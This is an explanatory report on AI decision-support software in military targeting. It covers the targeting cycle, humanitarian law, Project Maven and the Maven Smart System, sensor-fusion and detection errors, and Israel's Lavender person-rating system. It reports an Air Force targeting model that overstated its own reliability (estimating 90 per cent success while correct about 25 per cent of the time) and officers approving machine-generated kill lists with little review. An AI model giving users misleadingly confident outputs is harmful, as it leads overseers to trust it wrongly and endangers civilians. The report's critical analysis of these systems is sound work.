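# Military decision-support systems for targeting and the changing role of the officer who uses them

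## What a decision-support system is and how a strike is decided

A military decision-support system is software that describes a situation, predicts how it will develop or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces use such software for supply, maintenance and war-gaming, and also for targeting (choosing what to attack and how), where its errors can kill. Before an officer approves a strike, software may have picked the target out of sensor data, recommended a weapon and forecast the casualties. What the officer still contributes depends on what the software does at each step and on who has the authority to turn its output into an attack.

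Decision-support software can describe, predict or recommend, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Software describes when it filters and flags information, for instance by marking every vehicle in a drone's video that resembles a rocket launcher. It predicts when it forecasts where the launcher will be in an hour. It recommends when it proposes adding the launcher to the list of things that may be attacked (a target nomination), or when it ranks possible courses of action, which are plans that set who does what, with which means and in what order. A given system might perform only one of these functions.

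Describing may be the hardest of these functions to check, although it looks the most harmless. Users are more likely to ask why the software nominated a target than why a map shows what it does. Blanchard and Bruun point out that designers intend the software to leave information out, because its purpose is to filter out noise, and that even a tool that only ranks targets influences which ones its user sees. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens human judgement, and they find many instances where it appears to do the opposite. They keep the term because it is widely used.

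### How an autonomous weapon differs

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. People decide beforehand, in general terms, which types of target it should attack, in what area and for how long. The weapon then applies those decisions to whatever its sensors detect. The user of a decision-support system, by contrast, decides about a particular object on the screen. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the phase where forces carry out the attack, while a decision-support system can be used from the first planning to the assessment afterwards.

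Suppose an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system each misidentify a civilian lorry as a rocket launcher, an error known as a false positive. The weapon attacks the lorry unless something stops it. The support system only displays a symbol on a screen, so an attack follows only if a person believes the symbol and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore call the weapon's risk direct and the support system's risk indirect. Their safeguards for the weapon are limits on target type, area and duration, plus a means of switching it off. For the support system, the main safeguard is a user who can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

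The software can also lead indirectly to a mistaken strike by omitting information. An officer may approve an attack on a real launcher without knowing that families live in the house beside it, because the display left them out. Since the launcher is a real target, a habit of questioning nominations would not catch the mistake.

The two kinds of system are not always easy to tell apart. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. Switching modes moves the same equipment from one category to the other. Some experimental programmes also connect the advisory software to fire control so that it can cue a weapon automatically for its user, which removes steps between an output and a shot. Blanchard and Bruun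 conclude that the category depends more on configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements than on anything intrinsic to the machine.

A rough test for telling a decision-support system from an autonomous weapon is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. A decision-support system leads to no attack unless a person acts. If the attack goes ahead anyway, the system is working as an autonomous weapon, even when someone is supervising it and ready to override it.

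This test misses a case that worries Blanchard and Bruun more than the Patriot does, in which an officer short of time may approve whatever appears on the screen. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice (or lack of a warning) more than its accuracy warrants, makes this more likely. In such a case a person still formally makes every decision, but in practice the software has become what they call a de facto autonomous weapon. Their example is Habsora, or "Gospel", which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets in rapid cycles while human operators keep the formal authority to strike. They rely on press reports, and they present it as a risk of such an arrangement that officers will come to approve targets automatically. Whether officers actually do so is an empirical question that a description of the software can't answer.

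### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the repeated sequence in which armed forces set objectives, develop targets and choose means, carry out the attack, and assess the result. Blanchard and Bruun condensed these four phases from several published doctrines. In practice, staffs go back to earlier phases and often work on several at once. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021) divides the same work into six phases. It gives the commander's decision its own phase, whereas in the four-phase version the decision falls somewhere between developing the target and attacking it.

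In the first phase, the commander sets objectives. Based on these, the Air Force considers a potential target worth attacking only to the extent that it enables something the commander needs to stop. Being a crucial part of an enemy system is not enough by itself. Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that meaningful use of AI in this phase was probably still more aspiration than fact.

The second phase contains most of the desk work. Target developers start from the effect the commander wants and work down from a whole system, such as air defence, to a single site and the parts of it that matter. They assemble a folder on each candidate target, drawing on a target database, which is the official record of sites and their functions and locations. Each candidate then goes through vetting and validation. Vetting tests whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate. Validation tests whether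 an attack would be lawful and serve the commander's objectives. It includes questions that a score or ranking would not obviously answer, such as how the attack would affect public opinion and what would happen if nobody attacked the target.

While the staff develops candidate targets, it also compiles a no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that may not be attacked while they keep their protection. A place can come off the list if the enemy starts using it for military purposes, but the Air Force's rules require approval at national level. The staff can also move a candidate target to the no-strike list if further work shows that attacking it might be unlawful.

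The staff also chooses weapons in this phase and prepares a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm the attack may do to civilians and civilian objects. The result is a prioritized list of targets, usually longer than the available forces can handle.

In the third phase, units plan their missions and attack. The unit that flies the mission is responsible for the accuracy of its target data. The Air Force wants it to check the integrity of coordinates, impact angles and fuze instructions when direct electronic transfer fails or is unavailable. The doctrine does not specify the same check when the transfer works, a small example of a data link replacing a human reader. The fourth phase includes battle damage assessment, an estimate of what the attack hit and its effect, which helps the staff decide whether to strike again.

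Planned attacks move through this cycle much more slowly than attacks on targets that appear at short notice. The Air Force calls planned attacks deliberate targeting. Its planners work 72 to 96 hours ahead and write an air tasking order, which assigns missions to units, for each 24-hour period. Five orders are usually in progress at once: one that the staff is assessing, one that crews are flying, and three at different stages of preparation.

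Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late for the planned process. It has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding detects something that may be a target, fixing identifies and locates it well enough to attack, and tracking keeps sensors on it. The "target" step covers nearly everything that the planned process spreads over days, including the check against the no-strike list, the choice of weapon, the collateral damage estimate and the approval. The Air Force says this step can be the longest and recommends running its parts alongside the other steps.

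An attack is deliberate if the intelligence for it arrives in time for the next tasking order and dynamic if it arrives later, whether or not the target moves. A fixed building, for example, can be watched for weeks and become a target only when a certain person walks in, so an attack on it can be either.

According to the Air Force, dynamic targeting follows substantially the same steps as deliberate targeting but on a different timeline. That rule is clear, but it may be hard to follow in practice, because a team may have only minutes for checks that otherwise take three days. Faster software can help most under this time pressure, but officers also have the least time to question its output.

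### The people in a targeting cell

A targeting cell is the group of staff who prepare attacks for a commander. The intelligence analyst uses imagery, intercepted signals and human sources to work out what an object is and what it does. An object's function is much harder to establish than its appearance. The Air Force warns that staff usually can't observe function directly and may have to infer it or even speculate.

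The target developer links the object the analyst identified to the commander's objective and writes the target nomination. The weaponeer chooses the weapon, fuze and aim point expected to cause the desired damage. The weaponeer's calculation gives a probability, which is an average over many hypothetical repetitions of the attack and does not guarantee the result of any single bomb. In American practice, the same specialists, known as targeteers, may do both jobs.

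The legal adviser, called a judge advocate in the American forces, reviews targets against the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the commander's directives on when and how forces may fight. The lawyer gives advice, but the commanders and operators make the final decision.

The engagement authority is the officer entitled to approve a particular attack, and that officer's rank varies. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, approves planned missions, and the air commander then passes authority to engage down to the crews. For targets that appear at short notice, the air commander may delegate approval to the head of the operations floor. Some sensitive targets need approval from a level above the joint force commander.

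These people may work in different places. Major General Margaret Woodward, who led the U.S. air forces for Africa during Operation Odyssey Dawn in 2011, said that the Air Force Targeting Center, a separate support organisation, had developed about 75 per cent of the operation's targets and 90 per cent of its weaponeering solutions. It also produced about three quarters of the collateral damage estimates. The officer who approved a strike was therefore relying on other people's work, often done far away, before any trained model entered the process. In nearly all cases, a machine's nomination should be compared with a folder compiled by people the officer does not know, rather than with the officer's own knowledge of the place.

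### The legal rules

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, apply to everyone in this process. *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), confirms that the rules cover AI as they cover any other means of warfare, and that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilian objects or at civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time.

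Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated concrete and direct military advantage. In an Air Force example, an armoured vehicle parked at a school is a military objective, but the commander must still weigh the probable harm to the people and buildings around it.

The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as possible. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive.

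### From planning tools to Project Maven

Military advisory software predates the current interest in AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the 1970s, when designers built it from complex decision trees and gradually added expert knowledge. Such programs follow fixed rules. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same output, and an officer who doubts the answer can redo the calculation.

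DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the research behind the best-known American planning tools of the 1990s and 2000s. DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, helped planners schedule the transport of troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1991. CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, took a commander's rough sketch of a brigade's plan and filled in tasks, timings and likely losses. Deep Green, a DARPA programme of the late 2000s, was meant to simulate many ways a battle might continue, so that a commander could prepare options before needing them.

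These tools worked mostly with an army's knowledge of its own units. CADET and Deep Green also needed assumptions about the enemy, but people supplied those. Project Maven, which the U.S. Department of Defense started in 2017, applied software to information about the enemy. Its first task was to detect and classify objects in drone video, of which there was far more than analysts could watch. It later grew into a wider targeting platform, the Maven Smart System.

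As the task changed, developers also moved from writing rules by hand to training models on large amounts of data, according to Wood and colleagues. An officer can't check a trained model by redoing its calculation, as they can with the range formula. Errors about targets are also harder to correct. A quartermaster will eventually notice if the software miscounts the army's own trucks, but the people in a building it misidentifies have no way to correct the mistake.

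### Recommendation, approval and order

The process described by the U.S. Air Force separates recommending, approving and ordering an attack. A nomination recommends a target but does not require anyone to act. The joint force commander, or a delegate, then approves all or part of the list of priorities, which makes an attack permissible. Only the tasking order assigns the attack to a unit and requires the unit to carry it out.

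A target can drop out before it is listed or before it is attacked. The staff may leave a nomination off the list. It also draws a "cut line" through the list where it expects aircraft and weapons to run out, and even a target above the line might not be attacked.

Software can now contribute to each of these acts by nominating the target, laying out the options for approval and drafting the order. The acts remain separate as long as a person stops at each one and could decide otherwise. Short-notice attacks create constant pressure to build software that merges them, so that one keystroke accepts the nomination, confirms the weapon and releases the order. If the log then records only that a human approved the strike, nobody can tell from it whether that person judged the target, the weapon and the timing, or just one of them.

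## How sensor data becomes a proposed target

Suppose an army hides a rocket launcher among farm buildings, where from above it looks much like an ordinary lorry. A radar satellite passes over at night, a drone films the farm an hour later, and a listening post picks up a military radio nearby. The three records differ in format and time. To turn them into a nomination, software has to place them on one map, find the vehicle in the images, and work out whether the records concern one object or several. It then looks up the site in the target database and ranks the vehicle against everything else an analyst could examine. Each step can introduce errors, and only some of them are visible on the screen.

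The American Maven Smart System (MSS) is the best-documented software of this kind. Officials, the supplier and journalists have described its inputs and what its users see, but they have published much less about how it matches and scores objects. For those steps, the general methods of data fusion (combining data from several sensors) are the best guide.

### How Maven grew

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes how Project Maven began with a demonstration. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software to go through drone video. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was impressed and approved the project in April 2017.

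Analysts had far more imagery than they could review. By 2019, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by Maxar's chief technology officer that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company's satellites took in a day.

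Google supplied some of the early algorithms. After its employees protested in 2018, the company decided not to renew its contract, but the algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ran out in 2019. Kraus recounts that another firm then maintained them until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work.

At first, military users viewed Maven's detections in the programs they already used to watch drone video. From 2018 Cukor worked with several organisations on a dedicated platform, and Palantir, a data-integration company, built the prototype that became the Maven Smart System (MSS). The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, including the models that detect objects, while MSS is the platform on which people see and use the results, and different companies build these parts. In *Building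 the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) counted at least 21 private firms involved in developing MSS with the corps.

In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record, a formally approved programme in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. The system has spread quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the start of the war with Iran. He did not say how often these people use it. If his figures are right, at least half of the September users had less than nine months' experience with the system.

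### Putting the feeds on one map

In 2024 U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, ran MSS on 179 data sources, according to Manson, whom CSIS cites. CSIS adds, citing industry sources, that the number has since grown significantly. The inputs include satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, location data from mobile devices and social media posts.

Many of these sensors had their own data formats. Before MSS, analysts might consult several disconnected systems, and even printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor estimated that they spent 97 per cent of their time assembling the data and 3 per cent analysing it. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* the claim by the Pentagon's AI chief that MSS replaced "six, eight, ten" such systems.

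To combine the feeds, software translates every record into a common form, with at least a position, a time, a source and an estimate of how far off the position may be. If a drone's software has the camera angle wrong by a tenth of a degree, a vehicle 10 kilometres away will appear about 17 metres to one side. In a town, that may place it at the wrong house. While director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the U.S. forces, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that a detection is a problem if nobody knows precisely where on Earth it is.

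Timing errors can shift an object's position on the map much further. Suppose the software stamps a record with the time it arrived instead of the time the sensor took the picture. With a ten-minute delay, a lorry driving at 60 kilometres an hour is 10 kilometres from where the map shows it.

A conversion mistake that shifts a whole feed by a kilometre is easy to spot, because vehicles can appear in the middle of a lake, but a map shifted by 20 metres looks normal. Unless the designers draw the uncertainty around a symbol, it marks an exact point on the map even when the true position could be anywhere within 200 metres. A feed that has stopped working is harder still to notice, because an area without coverage can look the same as an area without vehicles. Published accounts of MSS don't make clear how it displays position error, the age of a record or gaps in coverage.

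Each new feed creates more chances for such mistakes. According to Probasco, one strength of MSS is that units can connect sensors that were not part of the original design. The data from each of these sensors needs its own translation into the common form, and someone has to check that translation.

### Finding objects in images

Developers train an object detector on many images in which people have marked and named the objects. For a new image, the detector outputs boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developers or users set a threshold, the score above which the system reports a detection. With a lower threshold, the system reports more of the real launchers but also mistakes more tractors for launchers.

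A detector's "accuracy" can mean the share of the objects sought that it finds or the share of its detections that are correct, and the two can differ widely when the objects are rare. Suppose a set of images shows 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. A detector finds 8 of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990 vehicles, which adds about 20 false positives. It has found 80 per cent of the launchers, but only 8 of the 28 vehicles it flagged, or 29 per cent, are launchers.

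This may be why accounts of Maven's first deployments differ so much. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes a trial in the Middle East in December 2017, on video from small ScanEagle drones. After a week, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. A report on the drone news site UAS Vision adds that accuracy had been about 60 per cent a few days into the trial, before a handful of software updates. Kraus, drawing on Manson, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Later it sometimes helped them, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

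The trials took place in different regions, perhaps with different versions of the software, and none of these accounts defines accuracy. But even a single model could produce both results if it identified most of the real objects correctly and still put most of its boxes in the wrong place.

An analyst can check for a false positive by looking at the image inside the box. When the software misses an object, it draws no box, so an analyst who reviews only what the software flags will never find that object, however careful the review. People miss things too. During one live American raid, according to Kraus, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

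Detectors can also fail when conditions differ from those in the training images. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an example from Major General Daniel Simpson. An experimental program had worked with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its own estimate was 90 per cent.

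Engineers call a score calibrated if it matches the results, so that nine in ten of the boxes scored 0.9 are correct. The Air Force program was badly calibrated for the new angle, and the user could not have told this from a score of 0.9. A model that is well calibrated over desert can likewise be badly calibrated over snow.

Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps ran into a milder version of this problem while developing MSS in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that they noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. In a war, the same decline could go unnoticed for much longer, because nobody has a list of where the targets really are, as somebody does in an exercise.

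### Where the figures of 60 and 84 per cent come from

The most widely repeated comparison puts human analysts at 84 per cent and Maven at about 60 per cent. It comes from Manson's article "AI Warfare Is Already Here", which Bloomberg published on 28 February 2024. The Maven figure is unrelated to the 60 per cent from the 2017 drone trial.

Two summaries of the Bloomberg article differ on what the test measured. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, reports that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's rate is closer to 60 per cent and drops to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the 84 and 60 per cent figures for "objects". It adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate fell in other environments.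 Neither summary includes the number of images used, how long the analysts had to look at them, or how often they or Maven identified a tank where there was none.

The figures leave out false positives, so we can't judge from them how dangerous the errors are. "Correctly identify a tank 60 per cent of the time" could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks and missed the other 40. That is a military problem, but it doesn't by itself put civilians at risk. The phrase could also mean that 60 of every 100 boxes labelled "tank" contained a tank. The other 40 would then have marked something else, and some of those could have been civilian vehicles.

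The comparison also tests the analyst against the software, whereas in MSS analysts review the labels that the software proposes. The useful measurement would compare how well analysts do with and without Maven in the same amount of time. A review could remove many false positives, but it would recover missed objects only if analysts also looked at images with no boxes in them. CSIS writes that MSS can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, but it cites no measurement of either.

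Official claims since then have been more favourable and less specific. In May 2024, about ten weeks after the Bloomberg article, Whitworth claimed that NGA's models met or exceeded human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* makes the same claim without figures. The claim and the Bloomberg numbers could both be true, for example if NGA tested its models on clear satellite images and the Army tested them in snow. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that the software helped analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year, but this figure measures volume, not accuracy.

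No newer comparison with human analysts appears to be public. The developers worked with the 18th Airborne Corps in 90-day cycles, so if they have kept up that pace, they have made about ten rounds of changes since the article appeared. The 60 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well Maven works in late 2026. NGA's claim is also weak evidence, because outsiders can't check it.

### One vehicle or two

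Once the satellite and the drone have each detected a vehicle at the farm, the software has to determine whether it is the same one. A common method compares the distance between the two estimated positions with their likely errors. Say the satellite's estimate of the position has a typical error (standard deviation) of 50 metres, the drone's has one of 20 metres, and the two estimates lie 120 metres apart along a road. The typical error of the difference is √(50² + 20²), or about 54 metres. The 120-metre gap is about 2.2 times that error.

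If both sensors saw one parked vehicle, a gap that large would occur less than 3 per cent of the time. Software that allows a gap of up to three standard deviations will merge the two detections, while software that allows only two will keep them separate. Someone chose that limit, probably long before anyone looked at this farm. If the vehicle could have moved in the hour between the two images, distance helps little, and the software has to rely on features such as size and shape.

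Merging two objects by mistake is more dangerous than splitting one object into two. In the example, the radio may belong to soldiers who drove past and the vehicle to a farmer. If the software merges them, it records the farmer's lorry as carrying a military radio. The lorry may then look better confirmed than before, since two kinds of sensor seem to agree. A split makes an enemy unit look larger than it is, and after a strike destroys the launcher, its duplicate may remain on the map as a second target.

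Counting the same information twice inflates the probability assigned to a target's identity. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a launcher or a lorry, and each report favours the launcher by four to one. One report raises the probability of a launcher to 80 per cent. Two independent reports raise the odds to sixteen to one, or 94 per cent. But if the second report comes from an analyst who read the same social media post that produced the first, it adds no new evidence and the probability should stay at 80 per cent.

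Analysts can catch these mistakes only by opening the records behind a symbol and checking where each one came from, which takes time the software is supposed to save. Further layers of processing make this harder. According to CSIS, a former technology chief for Maven at NGA told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. Tracing such a pattern back to the original images would take a lot of work.

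### Looking up the place

The software can then compare the vehicle's position with the target database. If the vehicle is inside the boundary of a recorded site, the system can attach the site's name and function, which are not in the image itself. If analysts once recorded the farm as an ammunition depot, the system can describe a lorry parked there as a lorry at an ammunition depot.

The record may be out of date, or the position may be slightly wrong and fall on the neighbouring site. Either way, the screen shows a name and a category that look like established facts. Only the date of the last check and the evidence behind the entry would give an analyst reason to doubt them. The reasoning can also become circular if the depot makes the lorry look military and the lorry then seems to confirm that the depot is still in use.

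The check against the no-strike list depends on the same kind of lookup. In MSS, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A school missing from the list gets no blue box and looks like any other unmarked building, so the analyst will notice the error only if they happen to recognise the school in the image.

### Ranking and nomination

There are usually more detections than anyone can review, so the software has to rank them. A simple ranking might multiply the detector's confidence by a value for the type of object. Suppose staff give a launcher a value of 9 and a supply lorry a value of 5. A possible launcher with a confidence of 0.6 scores 5.4 and a lorry with a confidence of 0.9 scores 4.5, so the analyst would see the launcher first even though its detection is less certain.

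This may be reasonable, because a launcher is more urgent. But a target's rank is then a poor guide to how certain its identification is, and a user who sees only the order can't tell which of the two numbers put it there. Palantir and the Pentagon have not published the formula MSS uses, if it uses a single one. Other systems score individual people instead of objects, which raises further problems.

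Probasco notes that MSS can restrict data and adapt the display according to a user's role and clearance. This lets the United States share the platform with allies without giving them all the data. However, a second person who checks a nomination may have less evidence than the first, and may not know what is missing.

An analyst validates the label on a detection in MSS before it becomes a nomination, and the platform then sends the request to those who approve it. Central Command used Maven in this way to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven was used to find potential targets and that people double-checked them. She was defending her own command's practice and did not say how many detections the checkers rejected, which would have given some indication of how well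 both the software and the checking worked.

### Ukraine's shared maps

Ukraine built much of its targeting software for soldiers who had seen a target and needed to tell the artillery. A volunteer group, Army SOS, created one such program, Kropyva, in 2014. A reconnaissance soldier enters the target's coordinates in the app on an Android tablet, and the app automatically sends them to the nearest artillery battery and does the ballistic calculations. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners used it.

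GIS Arta, also built by Ukrainian developers, shares the locations of enemy forces in real time, using satellite, internet, radio and other sources. Journalists have compared both programs to Uber because they connect a request with whoever is nearby to serve it. Delta has a wider purpose, which is to give commanders real-time information and maps for planning. The Ministry of Defence created it with NATO partners, and the government decided in February 2023 to introduce it across the armed forces.

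It is uncertain how much AI these programs contained when Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed them in September 2024, and some experts called them "traditional software". A soldier who enters a target by hand in Kropyva has spotted it by eye or on a drone's video screen, which changes the kinds of errors that can occur. The soldier may mistype a digit or mistake a tractor for a tank. Three units may report the same tank, so that three symbols appear on the map. A soldier's report also has no tested error rate, so a gunner who receives it knows even less about its reliability than an analyst who sees a model's score.

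A gunner can ask the soldier who made a report what they saw. Different observers also tend to make different mistakes, whereas a weakness in Maven's detector, such as poor performance in snow, affects every unit that uses it at the same time and in the same direction. But with central processing, one team can fix a fault for everyone, and one set of rules can govern how the system merges reports. In Ukraine, many units used different programs that volunteers had written, and Forbes Ukraine headlined a November 2022 article "IT chaos".

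Ukraine also relied on central analysis, so the contrast is one of emphasis. Its forces have used Palantir software that combines commercial satellite data, heat sensor readings and drone footage. From 2022 the US 18th Airborne Corps also passed them "points of interest" that it had found with Maven. The Americans chose the term "points of interest" to avoid the impression that they were directly fighting Russia. According to Kraus, they often sent the elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The Ukrainians did not necessarily have the raw data behind each point, and had to decide for themselves whether there was a target there.

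### What a confidence score leaves out

If the detector gives the vehicle at the farm a well-calibrated score of 0.95 for the label "vehicle", there is a 95 per cent chance that the object in the box is a vehicle. But if only 5 in 100 vehicles in that area belong to the enemy's army, and nothing else sets this one apart, the chance that the box contains a military vehicle is just under 5 per cent. The screen shows the score for "vehicle" but not the chance that the vehicle is military.

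A better detector could close much of this gap by recognising a launcher directly, but it would not settle whether an attack is lawful. A lorry that carries rockets on Monday and grain on Tuesday may look identical from above on both days, so the image alone can't establish whether it is a military objective. Proportionality depends partly on who lives in the farmhouse, and raising the launcher's score from 0.95 to 0.99 gives the officer no more information about those people.

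The score also does not show whether the attack would be useful. The detector has no information about the commander's objectives. It may correctly identify a launcher that is out of rockets or abandoned and give it the same 0.95 as one that is about to fire.

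## How people and buildings are rated as targets

An analyst can look at a drone image to check whether an object marked as a lorry is one, but cannot check this way whether a man belongs to an armed group. Members often wear no uniform and live among civilians, so an intelligence service has to infer membership from indirect evidence. This includes whom a person calls, where he sleeps and how often he changes his phone, all of which can have innocent explanations.

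People also disagree about what counts as membership. In a statement on its data tools, Israel's army, the IDF (2024), says it may lawfully target people it has identified as members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who directly take part in hostilities. An intelligence officer who spoke anonymously for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) called the boundary vague and asked whether it includes someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or a former member. Two analysts with the same complete file on such a person could still classify him differently.

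### How a membership score works

Developers start with files on people whom analysts have already identified as members of an armed group. They turn each of these training examples into features, which are facts in a form that software can compare. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, in 2021, gave examples of features in a book he wrote under a pen name. According to +972 Magazine, these include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The software estimates how strongly each feature separates members from everyone else, then gives every person a score. Someone sets a threshold, and people who score above it go on a list.

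A feature can lose its value when conditions change. Suppose that 40 per cent of members change phones often, but only 10 per cent of other adults do. Frequent changes then multiply the odds of membership by four. Once bombing has driven people from their homes, perhaps 40 per cent of the others also change phones often, and the feature no longer helps to tell the two groups apart. Software that still uses the old ratio will raise the scores of people who change phones often because they were displaced. Human Rights Watch raised a similar concern in September 2024, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), though it cautioned that outsiders don't have full access to Lavender's inputs.

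When a rating draws on conversations, it also depends on how well the software handles the language. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, which the NZ Herald republished, described an internal Israeli audit that found some Arabic-language tools failed on key slang. Hamas operatives often said "batikh", or watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and the software couldn't tell this from talk about fruit.

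The training examples may also include only members. In the netzpolitik.org interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says that Lavender, the Israeli system for rating people, uses positive-unlabelled learning. With this method, developers have confirmed examples of members but none of non-members, and the software ranks everyone else by their likeness to the members. Rehak and his co-author, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, inferred this from press reports, without access to the software. If they are right, the developers could not directly measure how often Lavender flags civilians, because they had no set of known civilians to test it on.

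### Why a small error rate can produce many wrong names

In a hypothetical territory with 500,000 adults, 30,000 belong to an armed group and 470,000 do not. The software flags 90 per cent of the members, or 27,000 people. If it also flags 1 per cent of the non-members, it adds 4,700 wrong names, which make up 15 per cent of the 31,700 names on the list. If it instead flags 5 per cent of the non-members, 23,500 of the 50,500 names are wrong, or 47 per cent.

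A developer could truthfully say that the second system classifies 90 per cent of members and 95 per cent of non-members correctly, but a person picked at random from its list has almost an even chance of not being a member. The territory has nearly 16 non-members for every member, so the 5 per cent of non-members listed by mistake are almost as many as the members listed correctly. The same problem arises with rare launchers among ordinary vehicles.

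Human review can remove many of these errors if it brings in new evidence. Suppose analysts look for an independent human report on each of the 50,500 names, and find one for 80 per cent of the members and 10 per cent of the non-members. Removing everyone else leaves 21,600 members and 2,350 non-members, so the share of wrong names falls from 47 to about 10 per cent. If the analysts also require a second independent report, and find one at the same rates, the share falls to just over 1 per cent, but the two checks together also remove more than a third of the real members.

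### The threshold is a command decision

Suppose the army keeps the better system, which flags 90 per cent of members and 1 per cent of non-members, but lowers its threshold to get more names. The system now flags 95 per cent of members and 5 per cent of non-members. This adds 1,500 members and 18,800 non-members, so about 93 per cent of the new names are wrong, compared with 45 per cent of the whole list. A commander who knows only the average error rate would greatly underestimate the rate among the people he has just added.

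Developers can calculate such figures for every threshold if they have reliable data to test against. Those figures don't determine how many civilians an army should be willing to list by mistake to reach another 1,500 members. That decision belongs to a commander who answers for the attacks, although in practice a technician may make it by setting the threshold.

In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Col. Yoav", the head of the data science and AI centre in Israel's Unit 8200, explained how a system rated people by how closely they resembled known militants. He said that "we rank the results and determine the threshold" and that people make the final decisions. +972 Magazine, which obtained footage and slides, reports that he was describing a system the army first used in May 2021.

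A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that during the Gaza war, the army attacked people with lower scores on days when too few targets scored above the usual threshold. He said superiors shouted for more targets on those days. If his account is accurate, the number of strikes the army wanted helped determine who counted as a militant.

### What officers said about Lavender

+972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The magazine does not name the officers but says all six had first-hand involvement with AI in targeting. The officers said a system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

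Four of the six sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. B., one of the six, said this was the peak and that the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. The figure is therefore a count of the people rated above the threshold in use at the time, and does not show how many of them the army attacked. The army denies that such a kill list existed.

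About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then allowed staff to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior suspects, staff checked only that the target was a man, since the military wings have no women in their ranks. This check could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a civilian man. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and listened for a male or female voice.

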